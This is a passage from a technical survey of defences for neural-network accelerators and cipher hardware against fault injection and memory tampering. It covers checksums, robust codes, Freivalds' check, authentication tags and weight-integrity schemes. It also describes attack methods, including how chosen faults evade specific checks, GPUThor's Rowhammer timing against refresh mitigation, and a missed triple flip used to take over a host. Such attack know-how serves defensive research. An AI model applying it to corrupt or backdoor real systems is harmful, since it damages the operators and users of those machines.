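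Randomisation doesn't expose every identical fault. If the attacker flips the bit worth 8 in *f*(*x* + *r*) in both copies, the 47 becomes 39 and the 17 becomes 25, so the results are 3 and 19. The chip detects the fault because the bit was 1 in one copy and 0 in the other. With other random numbers, the bit would be the same in both copies about half the time, and the errors would match. Randomisation has no effect on a fault that hits both copies after the subtraction.

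Hommes and colleagues tested the defence on the microcontroller they had used for their backdoor attack. They first protected the routine that copies image data from one part of memory to another. Because copying leaves a byte unchanged, the protected routine loads each byte twice, each time adding a random number and subtracting it again. It then compares the two results, stores the byte and reads it back to check that it was stored correctly.

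The experiment used 500 electromagnetic pulses, timed to a moment when earlier pulses had caused faults. The program flagged 107 attempts (21.4%), and no fault escaped detection. The other 393 pulses apparently had no effect, so the evidence rests mainly on the 107. Even if every faulty attempt has the same chance of escaping detection, 0 escapes in 107 is still compatible with a chance of nearly 3%. The random numbers may also have contributed little, because loading the byte twice and reading it back would catch many single faults without them.

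Protecting the arithmetic adds much more overhead. The microcontroller has an instruction that multiplies two pairs of numbers and adds both products to a running sum. The protected version needs ten instructions, including four of these multiplications, and eight registers instead of four. Hommes and colleagues expect this to make the step about ten times slower, with further delays when the processor runs out of registers and has to move values to memory. Two coordinated faults can defeat either version of the defence. Adding more randomised copies would force the attacker to coordinate more faults, but would slow the program further.

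An accelerator could apply the method to a whole layer at once, so the random numbers and comparisons would add relatively little computation. Two randomised copies would still need four matrix multiplications instead of one, two for the *x* + *r* terms and two for the *r* terms. Because the weights stay the same from one picture to the next, the chip could compute *f*(*r*) in advance for a stock of random inputs. That would leave two multiplications per picture, the same as for ordinary duplication. However, the chip would have to store the random inputs and their results securely and replace them before an attacker could learn them.

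The number format may also have to change, because adding a random 8-bit integer to an 8-bit input can produce a 9-bit number, which doesn't fit an 8-bit multiplier. With floating-point numbers, the additions cause rounding errors, so the chip needs a tolerance again. The formula also fails for activation functions that aren't linear. For example, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero should return 5 for an input of 5, but with *r* = −7 both *f*(5 − 7) and *f*(−7) are zero, so the formula gives 0. Hommes and colleagues cite a separate version for the sigmoid, a smooth activation function. Matrix checksums use the same linearity to check the matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work, without computing the full result twice.

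## Checksums and error-detecting codes for arithmetic

An error-detecting code adds a few bits to a number, and a checksum adds a few numbers to a table. A chip can carry these extras through a computation and check them against the result. This takes far less work than full duplication because the extras are much smaller than the data. But many different results share the same extras, so some errors go undetected, and a skilled attacker may be able to choose one of them.

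### Parity prediction in cipher hardware

A parity bit records whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. It is easy to check stored data this way, because the bits shouldn't change. During a computation they do change, so the chip has to predict the output's parity from the input. Bertoni, Breveglieri and colleagues (2003), in *Error Analysis and Detection Procedures for a Hardware Implementation*, worked out how to do this for AES, which holds its data as 16 bytes. They gave each byte a parity bit and carried it through the four steps of a round:

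1. The substitution step replaces each byte with an entry from a table. The table also holds the parity bit of each entry. If an incoming byte doesn't match its parity bit, the table returns a deliberately wrong parity bit, so the mismatch survives.
2. The next step moves bytes around, and their parity bits move with them.
3. The mixing step combines four bytes at a time. The parity of each new byte depends only on three of the old parity bits and the top bits of two old bytes.
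4. The last step adds the round key bit by bit, without carries. The chip adds the parity bits in the same way.

The chip computes the actual parity of each byte at the end of a round, or of the whole encryption, and compares it with the prediction. Bertoni and colleagues estimated that this adds 10% to 20% to the hardware. In their simulations, the check caught every fault that flipped an odd number of bits. It missed 0.875% of faults that flipped two bits and about 0.003% of those that flipped a larger even number.

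Most of the missed double flips hit two bits of the same byte, which leaves its parity unchanged. The 0.875% is an average over random positions, but an attacker who can flip two chosen bits of one byte will escape detection every time.

### Errors that an attacker chooses

Gay, Karp and colleagues (2020) explain in *Error control scheme for malicious and natural faults in cryptographic modules* that engineers judge a code for reliability by the average case and a code for security by the worst case. Parity does badly in the worst case because it is a linear code, meaning the sum of two valid codewords is always another valid codeword.

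For example, suppose each number *x* carries a check value *w* = 3*x*, with arithmetic modulo 7, so (2, 6) is a valid codeword. If a fault adds 1 to *x* and 3 to *w*, the pair becomes (3, 9), which is (3, 2) modulo 7. The check passes because 3 × 3 = 9 also leaves a remainder of 2. The code misses this error for every *x*, since 3(*x* + 1) = 3*x* + 3. This happens because the error (1, 3) is itself a codeword. With *r* check bits, about one error in 2^*r* is a codeword, so longer check values make undetectable errors rarer but don't eliminate them.

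Robust codes compute the check value with a nonlinear function, so they detect every error for at least some data values. If *w* = *x*² in the same example, the fault turns (2, 4) into (3, 0). The chip raises an alarm because 3² leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, not 0. The error escapes only if (*x* + 1)² = *x*² + 3 modulo 7, which requires *x* = 1, so an attacker who doesn't know *x* has a one-in-seven chance of avoiding detection.

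*Robust protection against fault-injection attacks on smart cards* (2004) applied this idea to AES, using cubes instead of squares. This reduced the fraction of undetectable errors from 2^−*r* to 2^−2*r*, or from 1 in 256 to 1 in 65,536 with eight check bits. Tomashevich, Neumeier and colleagues later studied such codes by injecting faults on an FPGA (*Protecting cryptographic hardware against malicious attacks by nonlinear robust codes*). The codes that Gay and colleagues use can also correct a single wrong byte. With byte-sized symbols, any given error goes undetected for at most 4 in 256 equally likely data values, or 1.6%.

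This protection relies on data that the attacker cannot predict. A cipher provides such data because its intermediate values depend on the key, but in a neural network the attacker may choose the input picture, and many activations are zero. In the example with squares, an error that adds 1 to both *x* and *w* goes undetected only when *x* = 0. If 60% of the activations are zero, the error goes undetected 60% of the time.

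Robust codes are also hard to maintain through addition, because the square of a sum isn't the sum of the squares. Karpovsky, Kulikowski and Taubin, in *Differential Fault Analysis Attack Resistant Architectures for the Advanced Encryption Standard*, therefore split AES into linear parts, which they protect with linear codes, and nonlinear parts, which they check separately.

### Intel's protected AES engines

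*A 100-Gbps Fault-Injection Attack-Resistant AES-256 Engine* (2023) describes a fabricated chip that uses parity to check the linear steps and an arithmetic checker for the substitution step, which relies on finding the inverse of a byte. Inverses are easy to check because a number multiplied by its inverse must give 1.

The checks caught 99.1% of the errors when the team scanned the chip with a laser. On an unprotected version, the team needed 6.6 million encryptions to collect enough useful faulty outputs to find the key. The protected chip raised that number by a factor of 111, as expected if 0.9% of faults escape the checks (1/0.009 ≈ 111). The factor was 10,000 for low-voltage attacks, which corresponds to catching 99.99% of faults.

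The protection didn't slow the engine down. Maji and colleagues list its area overhead as 40%, including a laser detector, versus 104% for an older AES chip that duplicates its data circuits. A later Intel engine, in *A 4.7-to-5.3Gbps Fault-Injection Attack Resistant AES-256 Engine* (2024), adds only 12% to the area and covers all exploitable faults. It repeats each round in a different but equivalent number representation, so it is closer to duplication with two dissimilar copies. It processes only about a twentieth as much data per second.

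### Matrix checksums

Parity prediction doesn't work for ordinary multiplication because the parity of the inputs doesn't determine the parity of the product. The numbers 3 and 5 each contain two ones in binary, but 3 × 3 = 9 (1001) contains two ones and 5 × 5 = 25 (11001) contains three. The remainders of two numbers do determine the remainder of their product. For example, 16 and 9 both leave 2 when divided by 7, so their product must leave 4, and 144 does. But a chip that checks remainders this way needs a small checker at every multiply-accumulate unit.

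A matrix checksum covers a whole multiplication at once. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, traces the method to work by Huang and Abraham in 1984. A layer multiplies a matrix *A* of inputs by a matrix *B* of weights, and each entry of the result *C* is

Cᵢⱼ = Σₖ Aᵢₖ Bₖⱼ.

Adding up column *j* of *C* and changing the order of the sums gives

Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ = Σₖ (Σᵢ Aᵢₖ) Bₖⱼ.

The bracket contains the sum of column *k* of *A*, so the column sums of *C* must equal *A*'s column sums multiplied by *B*. By the same argument, the row sums of *C* must equal *A* multiplied by the row sums of *B*.

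Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The column sums of *A* are 4 and 6, so the column sums of *C* = *AB* should be 4·5 + 6·7 = 62 and 4·6 + 6·8 = 72. The row sums of *B* are 11 and 15, so the row sums of *C* should be 41 and 93.

| Case | Rows of *C* | Column sums | Row sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (19, 22), (43, 50) | 62, 72 | 41, 93 |
| One fault of +8 | (19, 30), (43, 50) | 62, **80** | **49**, 93 |
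| Faults of +8 and −8 in one column | (19, 30), (43, 42) | 62, 72 | **49**, **85** |
| Four faults in a rectangle | (11, 30), (51, 42) | 62, 72 | 41, 93 |

Column sums detect a single error but miss two errors that cancel within a column. Row sums detect that pair, but neither check detects errors at the four corners of a rectangle that cancel along each row and column. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi, 2026) constructs this rectangular pattern.

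Weighted sums detect more errors. *FT-Transformer* (2025), a scheme for protecting language models, uses one sum with weights 1, 1, 1… and another with weights 1, 2, 3…. With weights 1 and 2 on the rows, the second column should add up to 22 + 2·50 = 122, but the rectangle of errors changes the sum to 30 + 2·42 = 114. Napolean and colleagues show that an attacker can still evade *d* weighted sums in each direction with *d* + 1 suitably chosen errors.

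### Why the relative cost falls with size

Multiplying two *n* by *n* matrices takes *n*³ multiply-accumulates. The check needs about *n*² additions for the column sums of *A*, *n*² multiply-accumulates to multiply them by *B*, and *n*² additions for the column sums of *C*. If additions and multiply-accumulates count equally, the overhead is 3*n*²/*n*³ = 3/*n*, which is 3% for *n* = 100 and 0.07% for *n* = 4,096.

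The formula assumes square matrices. When a language model produces one word at a time for one user, the input matrix *A* has a single row, so its column sums are *A* itself and the check repeats the entire multiplication. Row sums work better here because the weights in *B* don't change, so the chip can compute their row sums in advance. With 4,096 inputs and outputs, each check takes 4,096 multiply-accumulates and about as many additions, compared with 16.8 million multiply-accumulates for the layer.

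This checksum suits the grid of units in an accelerator. A 256 by 256 array could hold the row sums of the weight matrix *B* in one extra column, which would add 256 units, or 0.4%. The extra units would have to be somewhat larger, since a sum of 256 weights needs more bits than one weight. The chip would also need adders to sum the outputs.

On a GPU, where the check usually runs as software, rereading the data can take longer than the arithmetic. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) notes that language models already spend much of their time waiting for memory, and proposes checksums only for selected layers. It estimates overhead by counting operations, which leaves out the extra memory reads. For graph neural networks, *GCN-ABFT* (Peltekis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2024) uses one checksum for a product of three matrices instead of checking two multiplications separately. This removes more than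 21% of the checking operations on average.

### Freivalds' check

Fixed sums have the same blind spots every time, so an attacker can work them out from the design. Freivalds' check replaces the fixed weights with random ones:

1. The chip draws a column of random numbers, *r*.
2. It computes *Br* and multiplies the result by *A*.
3. It multiplies *C* by *r*.
4. If *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* differ, it raises an alarm.

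Each of these three products takes *n*² multiply-accumulates, so the cost again falls as 3/*n*.

If *r* = (3, 5) in the example above, then *Br* = (45, 61) and *A*(*Br*) = (167, 379). The rectangle of faults gives *Cr* = (183, 363), so the check catches it. The error in the first row is −8*r*₁ + 8*r*₂, which is zero only if *r*₁ = *r*₂. If the chip draws each number at random from 0 to 255, the two are equal once in 256 draws on average.

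The same bound holds for every possible error. Let *E* be the difference between the faulty *C* and the correct one. The check passes only if *Er* = 0. If *E* isn't zero, at least one row contains a nonzero entry, say in column *j*. Whatever the other random numbers are, at most one value of *rⱼ* makes that row of *Er* zero. So the chance of a miss is at most 1/256, and two independent checks reduce the bound to 1/65,536. The argument requires exact arithmetic, which integer accelerators can provide if their sums are wide enough.

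It also requires the attacker to choose the error without knowing *r*, so the chip should keep *r* secret and preferably draw it after the multiplication. The attacker can also target the random number generator. If a fault makes it output only zeros, both sides of the comparison are zero and every error passes, so the chip should at least reject an all-zero *r*. Gay and colleagues similarly note that when a code uses random numbers, the generator itself needs protection from faults.

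Napolean and colleagues built this check for 8-bit integer multiplication on Nvidia's H100. It uses three random points and arithmetic modulo a 61-bit prime, which limits the chance of missing a fault to 2^−141. It detected every fault they injected, across seven types of fault and four matrix sizes. The check took 49% as long as the multiplication for *n* = 16,384 and 11% for *n* = 65,536. This ratio falls roughly as 1/*n*, but it is much higher than 3/*n* because the GPU has special circuits for 8-bit multiplication, while the check needs 64-bit arithmetic and has to read all three matrices from memory again. In a comparison of variants at *n* = 16,384, the check took 36.5% as long as the multiplication with three random points and 15.2% with one, which limits the chance of a miss to 2^−47.

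The team also stored *Br* between runs, because the weights stay the same. This made the check 6.43 times faster for a single row of inputs, but the chip must keep using the same *r*. Reusing *r* is harmless for the random faults they considered, but an attacker could try rectangles of faults in different columns until one passed. The attacker could then infer that two of the random numbers were probably equal, and the same pattern would keep working until the chip changed *r*. To protect against deliberate faults, the chip should replace *r* regularly and after every alarm.

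### Rounding and missed errors

A floating-point checksum needs a tolerance for rounding differences. The usual threshold is proportional to *Ku*, where *K* is the number of products in each sum and *u* is the format's relative rounding error. Khosla notes that the theory behind this threshold requires *Ku* to be at most 0.01. With *K* = 4,096, *Ku* is about 0.0005 for 32-bit numbers but about 32 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, so the threshold has no theoretical basis in the bfloat16 case.

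Khosla measured normal rounding differences on an Nvidia T4 GPU over 20,000 fault-free multiplications of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, then extrapolated a threshold that should cause one false alarm per million multiplications. A language model that performs 200 such multiplications per word would still have a false alarm about every 5,000 words.

At this threshold, the check caught 304 of 400 single flips in exponent bits (76%), but none of the 600 faults in the lowest bits of the fraction. Errors that small can still leak weights, as in the sign-flipping attack from *SNIFF*. Khosla also found that a simple "greater than" comparison could miss faults that made the difference infinite or undefined, a bug other designers could easily repeat. The program has to explicitly treat infinite and undefined values as faults.

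Tests on defective hardware were even less encouraging. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) added checksums to every linear layer while training a language model, using 32-bit format because the checksum threshold doesn't work for bfloat16. According to Khosla, the checksums raised no alarm on 14 of 15 machines known to produce wrong results, probably because the errors were small enough to pass as rounding.

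A simpler check flags only results that are too large. If a vector of inputs has Euclidean length 5 and a vector of weights has length 2, their dot product can't exceed 10. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that this check detects faults about as well as checksums in the linear layers of ordinary language models, with much lower overhead. Checksums remained better for the small layers that route words between parts of some larger models. An attacker can evade the size check by keeping wrong values below the limit.

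### Faults outside the multiplication

A checksum detects errors that occur between computing the sums and comparing them. Suppose a fault changes the 8 in *B* to 9 before the chip computes either the product or the check. The second column of *C* then adds up to 78, but the column sums of *A* multiplied by the faulty *B* also give 78. The check passes because the chip multiplied correctly, even though one of the weights was wrong. Row sums of *B* taken before the fault would reveal it, because multiplying *A* by them still gives 41 and 93, while the rows of *C* now add up to 43 and 97. Both the stored sums and the weights also need protection.

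A checksum also misses faults that corrupt a layer's inputs before the checksum is computed. The backdoor of Hommes and colleagues needs one wrong byte in an intermediate result. If the fault hits that byte in a buffer between two layers, the next layer's checksum is computed from the wrong value and the check passes. The chip could avoid this by adding up each layer's outputs as they leave the activation unit and using those totals as the next layer's column sums.

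A glitch that disturbs the array may disturb the checker at the same time. In Intel's 100-gigabit engine, the checking circuits have more timing margin than the data path, so when the supply voltage falls, the data fails first and the parity signals stay correct for about another 40 millivolts. An accelerator could use the same margin for its checksum adders, but this wouldn't help against a laser aimed at the circuit that compares the checksums.

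### Activation functions

Like randomised self-reduction, checksums rely on linear operations, so they cannot extend across an activation function. *MAED* (Ahmadi, Aghapour and colleagues, 2026) presents separate checks for three common activation functions, in response to an attack in which a laser made a microcontroller skip instructions inside these functions.

The sigmoid function turns any number *x* into *y* = 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*), which lies between 0 and 1. Rearranging gives *y*/(1 − *y*) = *e*^*x*, which the chip checks. For *x* = 1, the correct *y* is 0.731, and 0.731/0.269 is about 2.72, or *e*. If a laser makes the processor skip the minus sign, *y* becomes 0.269 and the ratio falls to 0.37, so the chip raises an alarm. The check for tanh is similar. Both checks can reuse terms that the chip has already computed for the exponential.

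For ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the method computes the output for both *x* and −*x*. Unless *x* is zero, one of the two results must be positive, so the check catches a fault that changes the output for *x* = 5 to zero. But if a fault changes that output to 7, one result is still positive and the check passes.

In simulations with random bit flips, stuck bits and skipped steps, the checks detected between 92% and 99.9% of faults in sigmoid and tanh. They detected about 93% of faults that skipped a single term of the calculation, which were among the harder ones to catch. Some of the missed faults had little effect on the output. Ahmadi and colleagues modelled the attack in software and didn't repeat it with a laser.

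| Platform | Function | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | Sigmoid | 0.13% |
| Microcontroller | Tanh | 0.005% |
| Microcontroller | ReLU | 100% |
| FPGA | Sigmoid | 29% (9 clock cycles instead of 7) |
| TensorFlow model on a laptop GPU | Sigmoid | 56% |
| TensorFlow model on a laptop GPU | ReLU | 11% |

The microcontroller percentages are tiny because the baseline is very slow. The unprotected sigmoid took 9.9 million clock cycles, and the protection added 13,120. The FPGA result is a better guide to an accelerator. Its extra latency is about 20% according to the abstract, but 29% when calculated from the cycle counts. The circuit grew by only 1.3%, and energy per operation rose by 30%. Many accelerators replace the exponential with a small table or a few straight-line segments, so the check would have no computed terms to reuse. The ReLU check transfers more easily because,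 although it doubles the activation unit's work, that unit handles only one number for every sum of hundreds or thousands of products.

### Random errors and deliberate faults in recent tests

Most recent work on matrix checksums aims to catch silent errors from radiation or defective chips. In *Low Overhead SW-based HW Fault Tolerance for tinyML and Security Applications*, Mueller-Gritschneder, Kappes and Geier combined checksums with duplicated instructions for three small networks on a RISC-V processor. Protecting only the vulnerable parts increased the running time by 9.9%, and the share of simulated bit flips that caused a wrong answer fell from 5.5% to 0.0025%.

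The slides also discuss whether such protection is worthwhile. In their example, a memory has one random bit error every 170 hours, or one per 6.1 million pictures at ten pictures a second. At that rate, a designer might gain more accuracy by using the extra time to run a larger network. This reasoning fails when an attacker causes the errors, because the attacker decides how often they occur. According to the same slides, standard software redundancy is poor at detecting skipped instructions, a common result of glitches.

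Other methods look for permanent defects. *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025) runs a short test whenever a small multiply-accumulate array loads new weights. The test hardware adds 3% to the array's area, but the tests would miss a brief glitch between them. *FLARE* (2026) uses special test inputs to identify which unit in an array is faulty, which an ordinary checksum on the output can't do.

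| Work | Protected computation | Faults in the test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khosla | bfloat16 multiplication on a GPU | Random bit flips added to the output | Caught 76% of single exponent flips, none in the lowest fraction bits |
| Napolean and colleagues | 8-bit integer multiplication on a GPU | Injected bit errors and constructed patterns | Caught all; 30% lower throughput in a medical language model |
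| *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* | Training of a language model | Real hardware defects | No alarm on 14 of 15 faulty machines |
| Mueller-Gritschneder and colleagues | Small networks on a processor | Simulated random bit flips | Wrong answers fell from 5.5% to 0.0025% |
| *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* | 8 by 8 array | Simulated circuit defects | 3% extra area |
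| Ahmadi and colleagues | Activation functions | Simulated flips and skips, based on a laser attack | Caught 92% to 99.9% for sigmoid and tanh |

None of these tests used a glitch, an electromagnetic pulse or a laser. A voltage dip that corrupts thousands of sums at once would probably be easy to detect with a checksum, because so many errors are unlikely to cancel. It is harder to detect a few well-aimed faults, errors below a rounding threshold, or glitches that also disturb the checker. Of the methods here, Freivalds' check with fresh random numbers has the strongest guarantee against errors an attacker chooses in integer arithmetic, but it covers only the multiplication.

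### Lookup-table encoding

One smart-card method stores each number as a codeword and looks up the result of every operation in a table instead of computing it. If a fault produces an invalid codeword, the table returns an error value. In *SNIFF*, Breier and colleagues estimate the overhead for a neural network on a small microcontroller. An ordinary multiplication takes four clock cycles, two to load the operands and two to multiply. The protected version takes seven, or 75% more, because it first clears three registers and then replaces the multiplication with a lookup. The protected version detects any number of skipped instructions, provided no two are consecutive.

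Memory is the larger problem. 8-bit codewords give 256 × 256 possible pairs of operands, so each operation needs a 65-kilobyte table. Breier and colleagues put the memory overhead at about 65,000%. Such tables are practical for a cipher because it applies a few operations to small values. The method doesn't work directly for floating-point networks, and even an 8-bit integer network loses precision because some of the 8 bits are needed for the check.

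An accelerator also needs many lookups at once. Giving each of the 65,536 units in Google's first Tensor Processing Unit its own multiplication table would take about 4.3 gigabytes of on-chip memory, and sharing tables would make the units wait for one another. Tables are even less practical for the running sums, which are typically 32 bits wide, because a table for adding two 32-bit numbers would need 2^64 entries.

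## Integrity checks on weights and inputs in memory

Duplicated arithmetic and matrix checksums can both miss a weight that changed in memory before the multiplication, so memory needs its own check. The chip computes extra bits when it writes the data, then recomputes and compares them when it reads the data back. On a smart card, this covers a few kilobytes of keys, programs and balances. A large language model has gigabytes of weights, and the chip may read all of them for every word the model generates.

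### From parity bits to replay protection

An error-correcting code adds several check bits to each word, whereas parity adds only one and misses double flips. The usual code for memory corrects one flipped bit and detects two, because any two valid codewords differ in at least four bits. After one flip, the stored word is still closest to the original codeword, so the chip can restore it. Three flips can leave the word one bit away from a different codeword, and the chip then changes it to the wrong value.

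A hash condenses a block of data into a short value and catches nearly all chance errors. But anyone can compute an unkeyed hash, so an attacker who can rewrite the memory can change the data and store a matching hash beside it. The hash detects such tampering only if the chip stores it where the attacker can't change it. It must also be cryptographic, because attackers can easily construct two blocks with the same simple checksum.

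An authentication tag depends on a secret key inside the chip, so an attacker without the key has to guess the tag. A guess at a 64-bit tag has a 1 in 2^64 chance of being correct. *SeDA* (2025), a design for secure accelerators, computes each tag from the data, its address and a version number. If the tag didn't depend on the address, an attacker could swap two blocks along with their tags undetected.

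The version number prevents replay, in which an attacker puts back old data with its old, valid tag. For example, the owner of a card that stores its balance in external memory could copy the block when it holds 50 euros, spend the money and restore the copy. If the chip increases the version number at every write, the old tag no longer matches, provided the attacker can't restore the old version number too. A chip with too many version numbers to store internally can protect them with an integrity tree. The chip computes a value over each group of, say, eight entries, then over each group of eight of those values, and so on until one value is left, which it stores internally. Each level adds memory reads, and a tree with eight branches per node needs ten levels to cover 16 gigabytes in 64-byte blocks.

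| Protection | Chance errors | How an attacker can evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Parity bit | Detects odd numbers of flips | Flip two bits in one group |
| Error-correcting code | Corrects one flip per word, detects two | Flip three or more bits in one word |
| Unkeyed hash stored with the data | Detects nearly all | Replace the data and the hash |
| Authentication tag | Detects nearly all | Replay old data with its old tag |
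| Tag with protected version numbers | Detects nearly all | Obtain the key or disturb the check itself |

Weights and inputs need integrity checks even when memory is encrypted. Accelerators usually encrypt memory in counter mode, which computes a string of random-looking bits from the key, address and version number and XORs it with the data. Flipping one encrypted bit therefore flips the same bit in the decrypted weight, so an attacker who knows where a weight's top bit is stored can flip it without knowing the key.

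### Bit flips in GPU memory

Nvidia's workstation GPUs offer an error-correcting code, but recent attacks using Rowhammer have shown its limits. Memory chips store bits as small electric charges that leak away, so they refresh every row within 32 milliseconds. Rowhammer repeatedly reads one row, which makes nearby rows leak faster, and a bit can flip before the next refresh.

*GPUHammer* (2025) described the first Rowhammer attack, which flips bits by repeatedly accessing nearby rows of memory, on an Nvidia GPU with GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory. Osborne (2026) reports in *AI's hidden attack surface* that a single flipped bit lowered a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Error correction stopped the attack because there were only about 16 flips per gigabyte, so two rarely fell in the same word.

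*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four GPU models with error correction turned off. Memory chips detect rows that a program opens unusually often and refresh their neighbours, so attackers also open decoy rows to mislead the detection. Earlier attacks opened the decoys as often as the damaging rows. Lin and colleagues worked out when the chip checks for frequently opened rows and, between checks, opened the damaging rows about 6.6 times as often.

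The GPUs store one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. In the four memory banks tested on each GPU, Lin and colleagues found 387 words with two flips, which the code can detect but not correct, and two words with three flips, which it can miss. They then turned error correction on for one model, the RTX A6000. A double flip occurred about once an hour, and each one stopped every running program until someone reset the GPU. The team also found a triple flip that the code missed and used it to take control of the host computer. After detecting a double flip, the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds, which was long enough for the team to take over a host that lacked a common memory protection.

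Error correction is still worth turning on. It uses 6.25% of the memory and slows programs by up to 10%, but with it on, most of these faults are corrected or cause a crash instead of producing wrong answers. Lin and colleagues found no flips on the newer GDDR6 GPUs they tested or on GPUs with HBM, the stacked memory in data-centre chips such as the H100. Later attacks may succeed on these GPUs, and server GPUs mostly rely on error-correcting codes of similar strength. Administrators can watch the GPU's count of corrected errors for signs of an attack, but the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

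A 64-bit authentication tag would almost certainly catch the triple flips. But the 10-millisecond delay shows that the check must finish before anything acts on the data.

### Why weights are easier to protect than activations

A chip loads a network's weights once and then only reads them, so one version number can cover the whole model. An attacker could replay only an earlier version of the model. The chip also reads the weights in an order fixed in advance. *MGX* (2020) and *GuardNN* (2020), two designs for secure accelerators, therefore derive version numbers from information on the chip, such as a few counters. *MGX* stores no version numbers in external memory and needs no integrity tree.

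Activations in an image network change with every picture, but if the schedule has each layer write its output once per picture, the picture number and layer number together can serve as the version number.

Language models are harder to protect because they store intermediate values for every earlier word in a cache that grows with each new one. If one part of this cache stores 128 16-bit numbers per word, each word adds 256 bytes, and a 4-kilobyte block takes 16 words to fill. A chip that writes each addition to memory immediately has to update the block's tag and version number 16 times. On a shared server, conversations also start and end unpredictably, so the chip needs separate counters for each one. In some language models, the set of weights used varies from word to word, which makes the reading order less predictable, although the weights' values stay the same.

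Inputs come from outside the accelerator, so it can't tag them before they reach it. A camera, for example, would have to share a key with the accelerator and tag each picture before sending it. If the accelerator computes the first tag itself, it will accept a picture that a fault corrupted on the way.

### How much data one tag should cover

A 64-bit tag on 512 bits of data adds 12.5% to storage, and *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that it adds the same share to memory traffic. The same tag on 4 kilobytes adds about 0.2%, but the chip has to fetch the whole block before it can verify any of it. The table assumes a model with 7 gigabytes of weights and memory that delivers 20 gigabytes per second, as in the larger accelerator that Xuan and colleagues simulated.

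| Data per tag | Total size of tags | Time to fetch one block |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 875 megabytes | 3.2 nanoseconds |
| 4 kilobytes | 14 megabytes | 0.2 microseconds |
| One layer of 200 megabytes | 280 bytes | 10 milliseconds |
| Whole model | 8 bytes | 0.35 seconds |

The chip can store a small block in a buffer until the check passes. A whole layer rarely fits, so the chip has to start computing and withhold the answer until the check is complete. With one tag for the whole model, the check finishes only at the end of the run. This is acceptable for a language model that reads all its weights for every word, because the chip can hold back each word until the check passes. But Maji and colleagues note that if the check fails, the chip has to fetch the entire model again. Their chip avoids separate tags by hiding a parity bit in each encrypted weight.

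Large blocks work less well for activations. One layer may write its output in strips while the next reads it in squares, and a chip that needs 64 bytes from a 4-kilobyte block must fetch 64 times as much data as it uses. *Seculator* (2022) calls even 512-byte blocks impractical for modern image networks because each layer reads in a different order. Xuan and colleagues choose a block size that fits both patterns. If one layer writes pieces 6 columns wide and the next reads pieces 4 columns wide, with an overlap of 2 columns, the parts to cover are 4, 2 and 2 columns wide. Their greatest common divisor is 2, so the chip uses blocks 2 columns wide.

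The chip can then combine the tags of all blocks in a layer into one by XOR, a bit-by-bit addition without carries. When a block is replaced, the chip removes the old tag from the total and adds the new one, without rereading the other blocks. But the order of the blocks doesn't affect the total, so an attacker could swap two blocks unnoticed if their tags depended only on their contents. Xuan and colleagues therefore include each block's position and layer number in its tag.

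### What encryption and authentication cost

*MGX* reports that its protection added almost no time or memory traffic to ChaiDNN, an open-source accelerator from the FPGA maker Xilinx. In simulations, the design of Xuan and colleagues ran 12.3% faster than earlier protected accelerators and was 87.6% more energy-efficient. That comparison doesn't show how much slower or less energy-efficient the design is than an unprotected accelerator, and neither paper's results come from a production chip.

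The cipher circuits would take up little of a large chip. Xuan and colleagues list an AES circuit with 78,800 gates that encrypts 16 bytes per clock cycle, using 165 picojoules. The H100 reads up to 3.35 terabytes per second from memory. Matching that speed at 1 gigahertz would take about 210 such circuits, or 16.5 million gates, on a chip with 80 billion transistors. They would use about 35 watts, or 5% of the chip's 700 watts. Computing the tags would add to this.

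A small accelerator may have room for only one cipher circuit. It could use the same pad for several 16-byte pieces, but many activations are zero, and encrypting zeros reveals the pad. Xuan and colleagues propose combining the shared pad with different mixtures of the cipher's round keys, the internal keys that AES derives from the main key. This looks risky because if two pieces of the same block contain only zeros, combining their encrypted values cancels the shared pad and leaves a mixture of round keys. With randomly chosen mixtures, about 1% of such pairs would leave a single round key. An attacker could use that key to calculate the AES-128 main key and decrypt all the weights.

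### Lighter checks designed for neural networks

Some researchers have looked for cheaper checks by studying which bits attackers flip. The standard attack in this work calculates how strongly each weight affects the network's errors, then flips the most harmful bits one by one. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, found that 91% of the bits it chose in an 8-bit ResNet-18 were the top bits of weights. Their check therefore concentrates on those bits:

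1. It divides each layer's weights into groups of, for example, 512, placing neighbouring weights in different groups.
2. It reverses the signs of some weights according to a secret key and adds up each group.
3. It stores only two bits of each sum on the chip, the ones worth 128 and 256.
4. When the chip loads the weights, it recomputes the two bits and compares them.

Suppose a group of weights adds up to 300, or 256 + 44. The check stores the bits of the sum worth 256 and 128, which are 1 and 0. If an attacker flips the top bit of a weight of 5, the weight becomes −123 and the sum falls to 172, or 128 + 44. Both bits now differ from their stored values, so the check raises an alarm. Flipping the lowest bit of a weight changes the sum by only 1, which affects these two bits about once in 128 times.

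*RADAR* is well suited to detecting electromagnetic pulses that scramble many weights at once. If each damaged group has a one-in-four chance of going undetected, 20 damaged groups will all go undetected about once in a trillion attempts. It gives much less protection against a few carefully chosen changes to lower bits. Li and colleagues found that an attacker needed about 30 flips in the second-highest bits to do as much damage as 10 in the top bits, and they suggest storing a third bit to catch flips in the second-highest bits.

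*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) computes an 8-bit hash of each selected layer. It XORs a running value with the next weight, looks up the result in a shuffled table of the numbers 0 to 255, and uses the number it finds as the new running value. Every number appears in the table once, so changing a single weight always changes the final hash. If several weights change, the hash stays the same about 1 time in 256. The program reads the weights in a secret order, so an attacker can't work out which changes would cancel out.

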